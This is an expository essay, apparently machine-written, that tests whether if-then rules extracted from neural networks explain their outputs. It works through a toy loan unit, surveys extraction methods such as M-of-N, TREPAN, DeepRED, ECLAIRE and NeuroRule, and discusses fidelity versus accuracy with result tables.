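# Whether rules extracted from neural networks explain their outputs

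## Networks, rules and the claim to be tested

A neural network is a computer program that uses many small sums to turn a list of numbers into an output, such as a diagnosis, a label for a picture or a decision on a loan. The settings of those sums come from training on examples, and nobody can read them as reasons. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to make up for this by restating what a trained network does as if-then rules, or by building networks whose output is already in the form of a rule. The usual view in this literature is that rules make a network's outputs more explainable. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), for instance, conclude in *NeuroRule* that rule sets can make opaque networks "explainable and therefore useful" where trust matters most. This view rests on assumptions that are usually left out when it is stated briefly.

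### How a network computes an output

A network consists of units joined by connections. Each connection carries a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit influences the next and in which direction. A unit multiplies each incoming number by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*. The result is the unit's activation:

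activation = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias)

In the simplest case, *f* is a threshold function, which gives an activation of 1 if the total is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A common smooth alternative is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1.

The units are arranged in layers. The activations of the input layer are the data, those of the output layer are the answer, and one or more hidden layers lie between them. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the hidden units as transforming the inputs into new quantities from which the output units can more easily compute the answer. Training repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a set of examples and shifts each weight and bias slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A conventional network has only such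 layers, with no part designed to be read as a rule.

Suppose a lender uses the smallest possible network, a single threshold unit with three inputs. Input *a* is 1 if the applicant has a stable income, *b* is 1 if the applicant has no arrears, and *c* is 1 if the applicant owns a home; otherwise each is 0. The unit approves the loan when 0.9*a* + 1.1*b* + 1.0*c* − 1.5 is at least 0. The inputs have only eight possible combinations, which are easy to list.

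| Stable income (*a*) | No arrears (*b*) | Owns home (*c*) | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | decline |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | decline |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | decline |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | approve |

The unit approves everyone who meets at least two of the three conditions and declines everyone else, so its four decimal numbers can be written as one short rule.

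### Rules, rule sets and decision trees

A rule is an if-then statement whose conditions, or antecedents, are tests on the input and whose consequence is an output. "If at least 2 of *a*, *b* and *c* hold, approve" is an m-of-n rule, which applies when at least m of its n conditions hold. Expressing it with only "and" takes a set of three rules: approve if *a* and *b*, approve if *a* and *c*, and approve if *b* and *c*. A default rule, "otherwise decline", covers the remaining applicants. Conditions can also compare a number with a cut-off. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) gives a toy rule that assigns high risk to smokers over 60.

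A decision tree arranges the tests in branching order. The loan tree tests income first, then arrears. Applicants with a stable income and no arrears get the loan, and applicants with an unstable income and arrears do not. For everyone else, the tree then tests home ownership, and only homeowners get the loan. Each path from the root of the tree to a final output, or leaf, is a rule. The tree, the rule set and the m-of-n rule give the same output for all eight applicants but list different conditions. For a homeowner with a stable income and arrears, the path to approval includes her arrears as a condition, although a loan officer would not give them as a reason for lending to her.

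Craven works through a similar unit with five inputs, and his way of checking a rule also works here. The rule "if *a* and *b*, approve" holds whatever the third input is, because those two conditions bring the total to 0.5 and owning a home can only raise it. The rule needs both conditions, because if either is removed, the total can fall below 0.

The rule discards the difference between a total of 0.4 and a total of 1.5, and the fact that arrears weigh more than home ownership. Some changes in the network would also leave the rule the same. The weight on *b* could rise from 1.1 to 1.4 without changing it, but at 1.5 a clean payment record would be enough on its own, and the right rule would become "*b*, or both *a* and *c*".

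### Why larger networks resist this reading

Craven points out that a finite set of if-then rules can completely describe any network whose inputs and outputs take only discrete values, such as yes and no, because the number of possible inputs is finite. This guarantee is of little practical use, since thirty yes-or-no inputs already allow more than a billion combinations, and a short rule set may not cover them.

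If every unit in a bigger network is either clearly on or clearly off, we can read the units one at a time, as with the loan, and chain the rules together. With smooth functions, many units are neither. Suppose the loan unit receives its three inputs from other units instead of from a form, with activations of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1. Rounding these to on, on and off and applying the 2-of-3 rule would predict approval. But the actual total is 0.9 × 0.55 + 1.1 × 0.55 + 1.0 × 0.1 − 1.5, or −0.3, so the unit's output is a rejection. In a network of thousands of units, errors like this carry over from one unit to the next.

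The hidden units may also be hard to interpret. Suppose the lender replaces the three boxes on the form with three years of bank transactions. Nothing in training ensures that any hidden unit will correspond to "stable income". Craven describes the usual result as a distributed representation, in which a pattern of activation across many hidden units encodes each meaningful property, and each unit helps encode several properties. A weight of 0.9 then applies to a unit that doesn't stand for any single named property. The effect of one input may also depend on the others, and may even change direction with them, so nobody can work it out from that input alone.

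Stan and colleagues put the size of present deep networks at millions to trillions of parameters, but even much smaller networks can be hard to describe with compact rules. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun trained a network with five hidden units to model the position of a robot arm, and looked for rules separating safe joint settings from those that would drive the arm into the table. His method examined the network as a whole and accepted a rule only if it could prove that the rule matched the network's output for every input it covered. Some rules were broad, including one that set upper limits on only two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all settings. Near the border between safe and unsafe settings, the rules became narrow and numerous. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and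 10,000 still left 15.6% uncovered. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for arbitrary networks, and suggested that networks "are their own best description".

### Two distinctions

An explanation can be global or local. A global explanation accounts for a model's behaviour on all inputs, as "at least 2 of 3" does for the loan unit. A local explanation accounts for one output, for example that an applicant got the loan because she has a stable income and no arrears. Patients and borrowers often want only a local explanation, while an auditor may need a global one. Kodavanti and colleagues present global explanation as an advantage of rules. They contrast rule sets with LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature attribution methods, which give each input a score for its influence on a single output.

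Rules can also enter at different stages. Rule extraction derives them from a trained network without changing it. Other methods train a network to respect rules that people supply, though the trained network may not contain a readable rule. A hybrid network has a symbolic part from the start, so its output comes with a rule, a formula or a trace of reasoning steps. Of the 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that Stan and colleagues reviewed, 79 extracted rules or similar descriptions, 71 supplied knowledge during training and 123 built hybrids.

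The choice affects how much anyone has to prove. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which proposes a hybrid design, claims that extraction after training brings an "irreducible fidelity gap", where fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. In its own design, the formula represents the network exactly under certain conditions. The claim about extraction is too general, because the loan rule comes from a finished unit and is exact, and Thrun's rules came with proofs. To be exact, however, Thrun's rules had to be long and leave part of the input space uncovered.

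### From MYCIN to Gallant's networks

The wish for rules comes from expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. The standard example is MYCIN, developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program prompts a physician to enter whether a patient's infection began in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays Rule 037. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). Under this rule, if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY displays Rule 003, which uses that category to identify the organism. The command HOW traces an established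 fact to the rule that produced it or to the physician's earlier answer.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning with little extra work because it displayed the same rules it ran and kept a record of which had succeeded and which had failed. The explanation facility grew out of a debugging command. The program's intended users were physicians, and *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, cites a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable clinical advice program.

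A neural network has no if-then rules to display, but MACIE, the program described in Gallant's (1987) *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, justified its conclusions with them. MACIE stored its knowledge as a table of whole-number weights and produced the rules "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base". Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field of rule extraction to Gallant's work on these "connectionist" (network-based) expert systems.

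In a small example of Gallant's, a network's weights yield a definite conclusion from incomplete information. Of three conclusions, G1, G2 and G3, the one with the highest total wins. Each of three inputs counts as +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 while unknown. When only the second input is known, and it is true, G3's total is 4 and G2's is −3. The two unknown inputs have nearly the same weights for G2 as for G3, so together they can narrow the gap of 7 by at most 2. MACIE can therefore exclude G2 without the missing values, so the network has a valid rule that nobody wrote, "if the second input is true, G2 is false".

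Gallant also had a reason for not starting from rules. He imagined a lemonade plant with eight unreliable gauges, two of them for hydrogen, and argued that a hand-written rule about the hydrogen gauges would be brittle because it would ignore the other six. His trained network could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges were normal, provided the other readings fitted the pattern, and a short rule about the hydrogen gauges would miss that case. Part of the network's advantage therefore came from evidence that short rules leave out, which makes it a little awkward to ask for short rules afterwards. Researchers still asked for them, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that without some capacity for explanation, trained networks might never realise their full potential.

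### The argument and its five premises

The claim has changed little since then, although the networks have. Stan and colleagues write that many popular explanation methods give "only shallow insights", whereas symbolic explanations such as rules and trees can answer the "how" and the "why". Few authors set out the steps between having a rule and having an explanation. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

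1. The rules report what the network does.
2. People can understand the rules.
3. A true, readable rule that covers a case explains the output in that case.
4. The terms in the rules mean what a reader takes them to mean.
5. Without rules, nobody can explain the output as well.

Therefore, rules make a network's outputs more explainable.

The sections below test the premises in that order and discuss hybrid networks after premise 3. Each premise can fail while others hold, and improving the rules in one respect may make them worse in another. Thrun's 10,000 rules, for example, satisfy premise 1 wherever they apply but are too many for anyone to read in practice. Stan and colleagues caution that symbolic form does not guarantee that people will understand the result, since that also depends on the size of the rule set, its logical form and how it is presented.

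Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook, because a rule that is both true and readable already looks like an explanation. MYCIN gives grounds to doubt that it is one. The program's rules were readable and were the ones it used, but its developers came to see that they lacked what *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls support knowledge, the links that show why a conclusion follows from its conditions. Physicians who knew those links needed only a reminder, but students learned that Rule 037 applied without learning why it should.

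Premise 4 is hardly an issue for the loan, where "no arrears" is an entry on a form. It becomes a serious issue when a rule's conditions refer to the inside of a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a rule that labels a photograph of a room "bedroom" when the network finds both a bed and a pillow but no sink. These conditions refer to activations of parts of the network, one of which is named "bed". If that part also responds to sofas, the rule may still match the network perfectly but mislead its readers.

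The word "more" in the conclusion depends on premise 5, which is open to question even for the lender's single unit. An applicant with a stable income, arrears and no home has a total of −0.6. Without using a rule, a loan officer with the four numbers can tell her that she fell short by 0.6. The officer can also tell her that clearing her arrears would have added 1.1 and owning a home would have added 1.0, so either would have been enough.

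## How rules are extracted from a trained network

A researcher can work out the lender's rule from the unit's three weights and its bias, or from the eight decisions in the table alone. In a 1995 survey, Andrews and colleagues classified extraction methods by this difference, and researchers still use their classification. Decompositional methods derive rules for individual hidden and output units, then combine them into rules for the whole network. Pedagogical methods relate the network's outputs directly to its inputs without examining its units. Eclectic methods examine the units but derive rules that connect inputs directly to outputs.

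The classification also covers the form of the rules, the computing time a method needs, and whether it works on any network or only on one with a special structure or training. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, restate its four criteria for the quality of the rules:

- Fidelity, as before, is how often the rules agree with the network.
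- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct output.
- Consistency is the degree to which rules from separate training sessions give the same outputs.
- Comprehensibility is how well people can understand the rules, which researchers usually estimate from the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Fidelity and accuracy can conflict, since perfectly faithful rules repeat the network's mistakes.

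The boundaries between the three kinds of method are loose. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify Thrun's method, whose rules came with proofs, as eclectic. *DeepRED*, a 2016 paper on deep networks by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, lists it as pedagogical. The label therefore gives little indication of how faithful the rules are. Of the 81 methods in the 2023 review, 78 aim at a global explanation and only three explain single outputs.

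### Searching the weights

The simplest decompositional method is a subset search, which looks for sets of conditions that are enough to switch a unit on, whatever the other inputs are. The loan unit switches on when the weights of the conditions that hold add up to at least 1.5. The search starts with single conditions, but none is enough, because the largest weight is 1.1. It then tries pairs. A stable income and no arrears give 2.0, a stable income and a home give 1.9, and no arrears and a home give 2.1, so every pair is enough. A rule requiring all three conditions would be redundant, because any applicant who meets it already meets the rules for the pairs. The search therefore ends with three two-condition rules. If a weight were negative, its condition would appear in the rules with a "not".

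A unit with *n* yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ subsets of inputs to search, so each additional input doubles the work. Early researchers had to limit the search. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a 1988 program by Saito and Nakano that allowed at most four conditions per rule but still produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

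### The M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the long rule lists from subset searches often hid a simple pattern. The three loan rules, for instance, are only a long way of writing "at least 2 of 3". They designed a method, called M-of-N, that looks for such patterns directly. It rests on the idea that conditions with nearly the same weight are interchangeable, so what matters is how many of them hold. The method has six steps:

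1. Sort each unit's incoming connections into groups with similar weights. Each weight begins as its own group, and the closest groups merge until no two are less than 0.25 apart.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete the groups that never affect whether the unit is on or off.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, since the changes so far may have shifted the point at which a unit switches on.
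5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite this as one or more m-of-n rules without weights.

On the loan unit, the weights 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 are close enough to form one group with an average of 1.0. No group drops out, and the bias does not need to change. Step 5 gives "approve if 1.0 × the number of conditions met is at least 1.5". An applicant can only meet a whole number of conditions, so step 6 turns this into "approve if at least 2 of the 3 conditions hold". If the weight on a clean payment record were 1.5, it would stay in its own group, and the method would give the correct rule for that unit, "*b*, or both *a* and *c*".

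The loan unit is too small to show what step 3 does. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik use a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. After averaging, three of the weights are 6.1 and four are 1.1. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two heavy inputs add up to 12.2. The light inputs therefore never change the outcome, so the method deletes them and the rule becomes "2 of {A, C, F}". In less clear cases, the method checks the training examples and deletes a group if no example's correct answer depends on it.

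Towell and Shavlik's method depends on a network built from rules that experts had already written, with a unit for each term, and then trained on examples. In such networks, the weights tend to form loose clusters and the units are nearly always either on or off. The method also keeps the experts' names for the units, assuming that training has not changed what the units stand for. Networks that start from random weights violate these assumptions, so the results may not carry over to conventional networks.

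Both test problems came from molecular biology. In one, the network had to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. Towell and Shavlik had 106 sequences, half of them promoters, and a set of rules from the biological literature. These rules required such exact matches that they recognised none of the promoters. In the other problem, the network had to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a gene's message. The textbook rules for this problem classified 61% of the examples correctly.

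After training, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks on both problems. On promoters, they were also significantly more accurate than rules from C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data. On splice junctions, C4.5 did equally well. The method reduced the promoter network's roughly 3,000 connections to nine rules. A subset search on the same problem produced an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, and those rules were less accurate. But several of the nine rules still contained weights, and the paper reporting these results describes them as "somewhat murky".

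The rules probably succeeded because their form suited the biology. A protein binds to a promoter if enough chemical bonds form, and it doesn't much matter which ones, so "at least m of n" is a natural description. The rules omitted an entire group of textbook conditions on the twist of the DNA. Other learning methods dropped or rarely used the same conditions, and Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the conditions were not important.

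On the training examples, the rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But most of this agreement came from cases the network got right. When the network was wrong, the rules gave the same wrong answer in only 10% of promoter cases and 31% of splice-junction cases. The rules therefore summarized what the network had learned about DNA well, but they were a poor guide to its errors.

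### TREPAN and the network as oracle

Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in the mid-1990s. TREPAN does not use the network's weights. It builds a decision tree as a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the network. An ordinary tree-learning program learns from the correct answers in the training data. TREPAN replaces these with the network's outputs, so the tree learns to predict what the network will output.

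TREPAN builds a decision tree from a trained network, using the network as an "oracle", a source that can label any example on request. Ordinary decision-tree programs run short of data because each test divides the examples between two branches. A program that starts with 303 heart patients may have only a handful left after four or five tests, and it must choose the next test based on those few. TREPAN can generate more examples. It draws a random value for each input from that input's distribution in the training data, makes sure the new case satisfies all the tests on the path so far, and has the network label it. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. Because it draws each input separately, some artificial patients may combine values that never occur together in real ones.

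TREPAN extends the tree where the greatest improvement in fidelity is possible. It gives each node *n*, or branching point, the score

*f*(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*))

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose that 40% of cases reach one node and the tree is right about the network in 90% of them. The score is 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04. Another node receives only 10% of cases but has a fidelity of 50%, so its score is 0.05 and TREPAN expands it first. This order matters because the tree has a size limit, and TREPAN may have to stop before it has dealt with every node.

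The tests in TREPAN's tree can be m-of-n conditions. TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the network's classes. It then tries adding another condition, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one, and keeps any change that improves the separation. On the loan unit, with all eight combinations equally likely, the search could begin with "no arrears", move to "2 of {no arrears, owns home}" and end with "2 of {stable income, no arrears, owns home}". This last test reproduces every decision, so the tree has one node. TREPAN would find the same rule as the M-of-N method without using the unit's weights.

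TREPAN makes a node a leaf when there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases that reach it belong to one class. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes. They compared the trees' performance on unseen examples with that of trees from C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a program that also uses m-of-n tests but learns directly from the data.

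| Task | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 84.5% |
| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 90.6% |

On all four tasks, the TREPAN trees were more accurate than the trees learned from data, and the difference was statistically significant for every task except promoters. The gain was largest for heart disease, at almost 11 percentage points over C4.5. The TREPAN trees were also small. For protein-coding DNA, the C4.5 tree had 155 internal nodes and the TREPAN tree had 10, although TREPAN's nodes were more complicated and contained 36 conditions in total. For heart disease, the trees had about the same number of conditions, 17.5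 for C4.5 and 20.8 for TREPAN.

For promoters, the tree matched the correct answers more often than it matched the network it was supposed to describe. Even a fidelity of 94.1% means that the tree and the network give different diagnoses for about one heart patient in 17, and the tree cannot explain the network's output for those patients.

These networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. TREPAN's design does not depend on the network's size or number of layers, since it only needs to query the model, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it could also describe models other than neural networks. But a network's size does affect how much of its behaviour a tree of 15 nodes can capture.

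### Deep networks: DeepRED and ECLAIRE

Decompositional methods had more trouble with additional layers, and most could handle only one hidden layer when Zilke and colleagues introduced DeepRED. DeepRED passes the training examples through the network and records every activation. It then works backwards from the output, starting with a decision tree that predicts the output from the activations in the last hidden layer. A path in this tree might give the rule "if *h*₂ is above 0.5 and *h*₁ is at most 0.6, the output is class 1", where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations of two hidden units.

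Nobody can apply that rule to a loan form because its conditions refer to hidden units, so DeepRED replaces them. For a condition such as "*h*₂ is above 0.5", it learns another tree that uses the activations one layer back to predict whether the condition is true. It repeats this for every condition, layer by layer, until the conditions refer to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into one another and removes contradictions and repetitions.

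The method can take a lot of memory and time because substitution multiplies the number of rules. If three rules describe when *h*₂ is above 0.5 and four describe when *h*₁ is at most 0.6, the single rule for class 1 becomes 3 × 4 = 12 rules. The number multiplies again at each further layer. In the experiments, 65 of 141 runs failed because they exceeded 10,000 megabytes of memory or 24 hours. On a network that distinguished the handwritten digit 1 from other digits, only 4 of 21 runs finished, and all four needed a preliminary step that removed unimportant inputs.

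DeepRED's best result was on a parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of eight inputs are 1. Tree-learning programs fail at this because no single input carries any information about the answer. A pedagogical baseline, which ran C4.5 on the network's outputs, never did better than chance on unseen cases. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network on all the others. The hidden layers contained information that C4.5 could not extract from the examples alone. But DeepRED produced 128 rules with eight conditions each, which amounts to a list of every input with a positive answer. On another artificial problem, which suited decision trees better, the baseline was both more faithful and more concise than DeepRED.

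*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication. ECLAIRE treats each hidden layer separately. It learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's activations, then treats the whole "if" part of each rule as a single condition. For the rule above, it learns rules that predict directly from the inputs whether "*h*₂ is above 0.5 and *h*₁ is at most 0.6" is true. If this takes five rules, those five replace the original rule. The numbers of rules are added instead of multiplied, so the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of examples and layers. A computer can process the layers in parallel because none depends on another's results. The rules from all layers are combined into one set, which decides each case by majority vote.

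The paper compares ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a pedagogical baseline that runs C5.0, the successor to C4.5, on the network's outputs. The table gives average fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | DeepRED | Pedagogical C5.0 | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (parity of two relevant inputs out of ten) | 88.1% (9,150) | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 92.3% (4,141) | 93.0% (22) | 94.7% (48) |
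| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% (599) | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (30) |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 81.0% (5,143) | 85.4% (58) | 87.4% (396) |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 86.4% (263) | 94.1% (151) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 4.1% (16,203) | 60.3% (468) | 55.7% (1,219) |

ECLAIRE was better than DeepRED throughout, usually with far fewer rules. Its advantage over the pedagogical baseline is harder to assess. On XOR the advantage was decisive, because C5.0 found no rule beyond a default answer. On the four medical and physics tasks, the information from the hidden layers added at most two percentage points of fidelity, and ECLAIRE needed two to ten times as many rules. On MiniBooNE it also took 49 minutes, while the baseline took about a minute and a half.

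ECLAIRE did worse than the baseline when it had to distinguish 26 letters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that when there are many classes, too few examples satisfy each intermediate condition, so the tree program has to learn from very unbalanced data. Letting ECLAIRE learn from the raw inputs as well as the hidden layers raised fidelity to 64.7%, but it also increased the number of rules to 1,842. In general, the rule sets grew with the amount of data and the size of the network. Using half the training examples cut the number of rules roughly in half and lowered fidelity by less than half a percentage point. The method also needed careful tuning for each task.

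### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to avoid choosing between slow methods that look inside the network (decompositional) and fast ones that do not (pedagogical). *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) aims to combine the efficiency of pedagogical methods with the faithfulness of decompositional ones, and to produce more abstract rules than the threshold tests of a decision tree. Kodavanti and colleagues still treated the network as a closed box but replaced the tree with an evolutionary search, which can favour short rule sets as well as faithful ones.

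Another strategy is to change the network so that rules are easier to find. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the original. Each hidden unit in the student converts its total into an activation using a smooth curve whose shape is also learned. The peaks, valleys and bends of this curve, together with a regular grid, divide the possible totals into intervals. In the first hidden layer, a unit's total is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each interval gives a condition that this sum lies between two bounds. The program combines a few such conditions into candidate rules and selects the rules that cover many examples with nearly uniform outputs. A small decision tree handles any input that no rule covers.

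On the MAGIC data, this gave 44 rules with an average of 1.86 conditions and an accuracy of 84.4%, compared with ECLAIRE's 396 rules, average of 3.82 conditions and accuracy of 84.6%. Gamal El-Din and colleagues report a fidelity of 91.8% for their rules and 89.4% for ECLAIRE's. The 89.4% seems to be a mistake, because it matches the ECLAIRE paper's result for breast tumour type. That paper gives a fidelity of 87.4% on MAGIC, which would make the improvement larger.

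The drop from 396 rules to 44 overstates how much easier the rules are to read, because a condition in ECLAIRE compares one input with a cut-off, while a condition in Bern2Edge can involve a weighted sum of three. The rules also come from the student, so they describe the original network only as well as the student copies it. The paper includes an experiment with a small language model, in which the authors replaced the activation functions but extracted no rules. They expect rules about such a model's internal activations to have "limited semantic interpretability".

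All of these methods approximate an already trained network or a copy of it. Some networks can be converted into rules exactly, but the resulting rule set can be very large.

### Why not learn the rules from the data?

Extracting rules from a trained network can produce better rules than learning them directly from the same data with a program such as C4.5. TREPAN's results on heart disease are the clearest example in the early literature. The network can label as many new cases as the tree-building program needs, and its labels may be more regular than the original ones, which can contain errors and chance variation. Kodavanti and colleagues add that the original data may no longer be available, which is a practical reason to use the network.

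Extraction can also remove some effects of overfitting, which occurs when a network learns accidental features of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. In early tests, the M-of-N rules were more accurate on new promoters than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik suspected that the method had deleted weak connections that reflected these accidental features. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the networks matched the rules' accuracy, which stayed about the same. This result supports their explanation. On an artificial problem with known rules, the extracted rules also needed fewer training examples than the network to classify every case correctly.

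The benefit is not reliable, however. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained C5.0 once on the correct labels and once on the network's outputs for the same examples. Using the network's outputs raised accuracy by one or two points on two tasks, lowered it on three and did not change it on XOR. Neither run generated new cases, which is TREPAN's main advantage. ECLAIRE, which also uses the hidden layers, was 39 points more accurate on XOR than C5.0 trained on the correct labels, and three points more accurate on two other tasks. It was seven points less accurate on letters and slightly less accurate on the remaining two tasks, although a measure less sensitive to unequal class sizes favoured ECLAIRE on both of those.

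A lender who only wants an accurate and readable model therefore has no general reason to train a network first. If a network is already deciding on loans, however, an accurate tree that C4.5 learned from repayment records may approve an applicant whom the network declined, and so fail to explain her rejection.

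## Whether the rules report what the network does

Premise 1 is that extracted rules report what the network does, and researchers usually test it by measuring fidelity. Zhou defines fidelity and accuracy side by side. Let *N*(*x*) be the network's output for an input *x*, *R*(*x*) the rules' output, and *h*(*x*) the correct output. Over a set of test cases,

fidelity = 1 − P(*R*(*x*) ≠ *N*(*x*))

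accuracy = 1 − P(*R*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*))

where P is the share of cases in which the two outputs differ.

### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Suppose the lender's network declines an applicant who would have repaid the loan. If the rules also decline her, they match the network but repeat its mistake, which lowers their accuracy. If they approve her, they make the correct decision but differ from the network, which lowers their fidelity. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, and it arises in every case the network gets wrong. Rules with 100% fidelity are therefore exactly as accurate as the network, and more accurate rules must disagree with it somewhere.

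One of Zhou's own methods produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting, and the reverse under another. The four criteria of Andrews and colleagues count both qualities as merits, so he could not use them to choose between the settings. Zhou therefore separated two purposes. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate and readable model, and the network is only a means to that end, so fidelity does not matter. The aim of rule extraction *for* neural networks is to understand the network, so accuracy does not matter. Zhou even considers it undesirable for such rules to be more accurate than the network, because they then fail to show how it works.

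Premise 1 concerns extraction *for* networks, so the standard is how well the rules match the network's outputs. By that standard, some successes of rule extraction look like failures. For example, TREPAN's promoter tree matched the correct answers slightly more often than the network's outputs.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) restates the dilemma for any measure of error. Bewley sees "no coherent halfway point" between using the readable model to replace the network and using it as a "scientific instrument" for studying the network. If the instrument generalises better than the network, Bewley calls this an "actively bad result", since it may hide the network's limitations.

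Bewley is mainly concerned with agents, programs that choose one action after another, for which fidelity scores can be especially misleading. In an earlier project, Bewley and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate car-driving programs. The largest trees scored above 99.9% on unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A small difference in one action changes the next situation, so a tree can drift into situations that the original program seldom met. Bewley therefore asks whether a fidelity score should cover the cases the original meets, those the imitation meets, or those that matter most to the user. The question also applies to networks that make single, separate decisions.

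### NeuroRule

The NeuroRule study of September 2026 shows how easily the two purposes get mixed up. Kodavanti and colleagues present their method as a way to make networks explainable but judge the results mainly by accuracy.

NeuroRule finds its rules by evolutionary search. It keeps a population of 100 candidate rule sets and, over 200 generations, recombines the better ones and randomly changes their conditions. It scores each candidate by the share of cases in which the candidate gives the same output as the network, so it selects directly for fidelity. A condition can compare an input with a cut-off or with another input. Every rule whose conditions hold adds a weight to the class it predicts, and the rule set outputs the class with the highest total. A default rule covers the remaining cases.

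Kodavanti and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, on three medical datasets covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. To test how well the models performed on unfamiliar patients, they divided each dataset into a middle part, with 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and tails, which contained patients with extreme values. They trained the networks only on the middle part and tested the models on unseen patients from both parts. For comparison, they also evolved rule sets directly from the correct diagnoses with an older program, EVOTER.

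On the tails, NeuroRule's rules were more accurate than the network in seven of nine comparisons. The largest difference was on the breast cancer data with the 80% split, where the network was right in 75.9% of cases and the rules in 90.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that rules, being simpler, capture general principles, while a network also learns chance patterns in its training data.

They report no fidelity for these tests, but the accuracies limit what it can have been. Where the rules and the network agree, both are right or both are wrong. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from cases where they disagree:

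|accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network| ≤ 1 − fidelity

On the breast cancer tails, the accuracies of the rules and the network differ by 0.909 − 0.759 = 0.150, so the two disagreed on at least 15% of the cases. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagreed on at most the sum of their error rates, 0.091 + 0.241 = 0.332, or 33.2% of the cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove the general inequality behind both limits in *How do I fool you?*. Applying it to the 80% split gives the ranges in the last column.

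| Test cases | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, middle | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, tails | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8–85.0% |
| Heart disease, middle | 88.8% | 90.0% | 78.8–98.8% |
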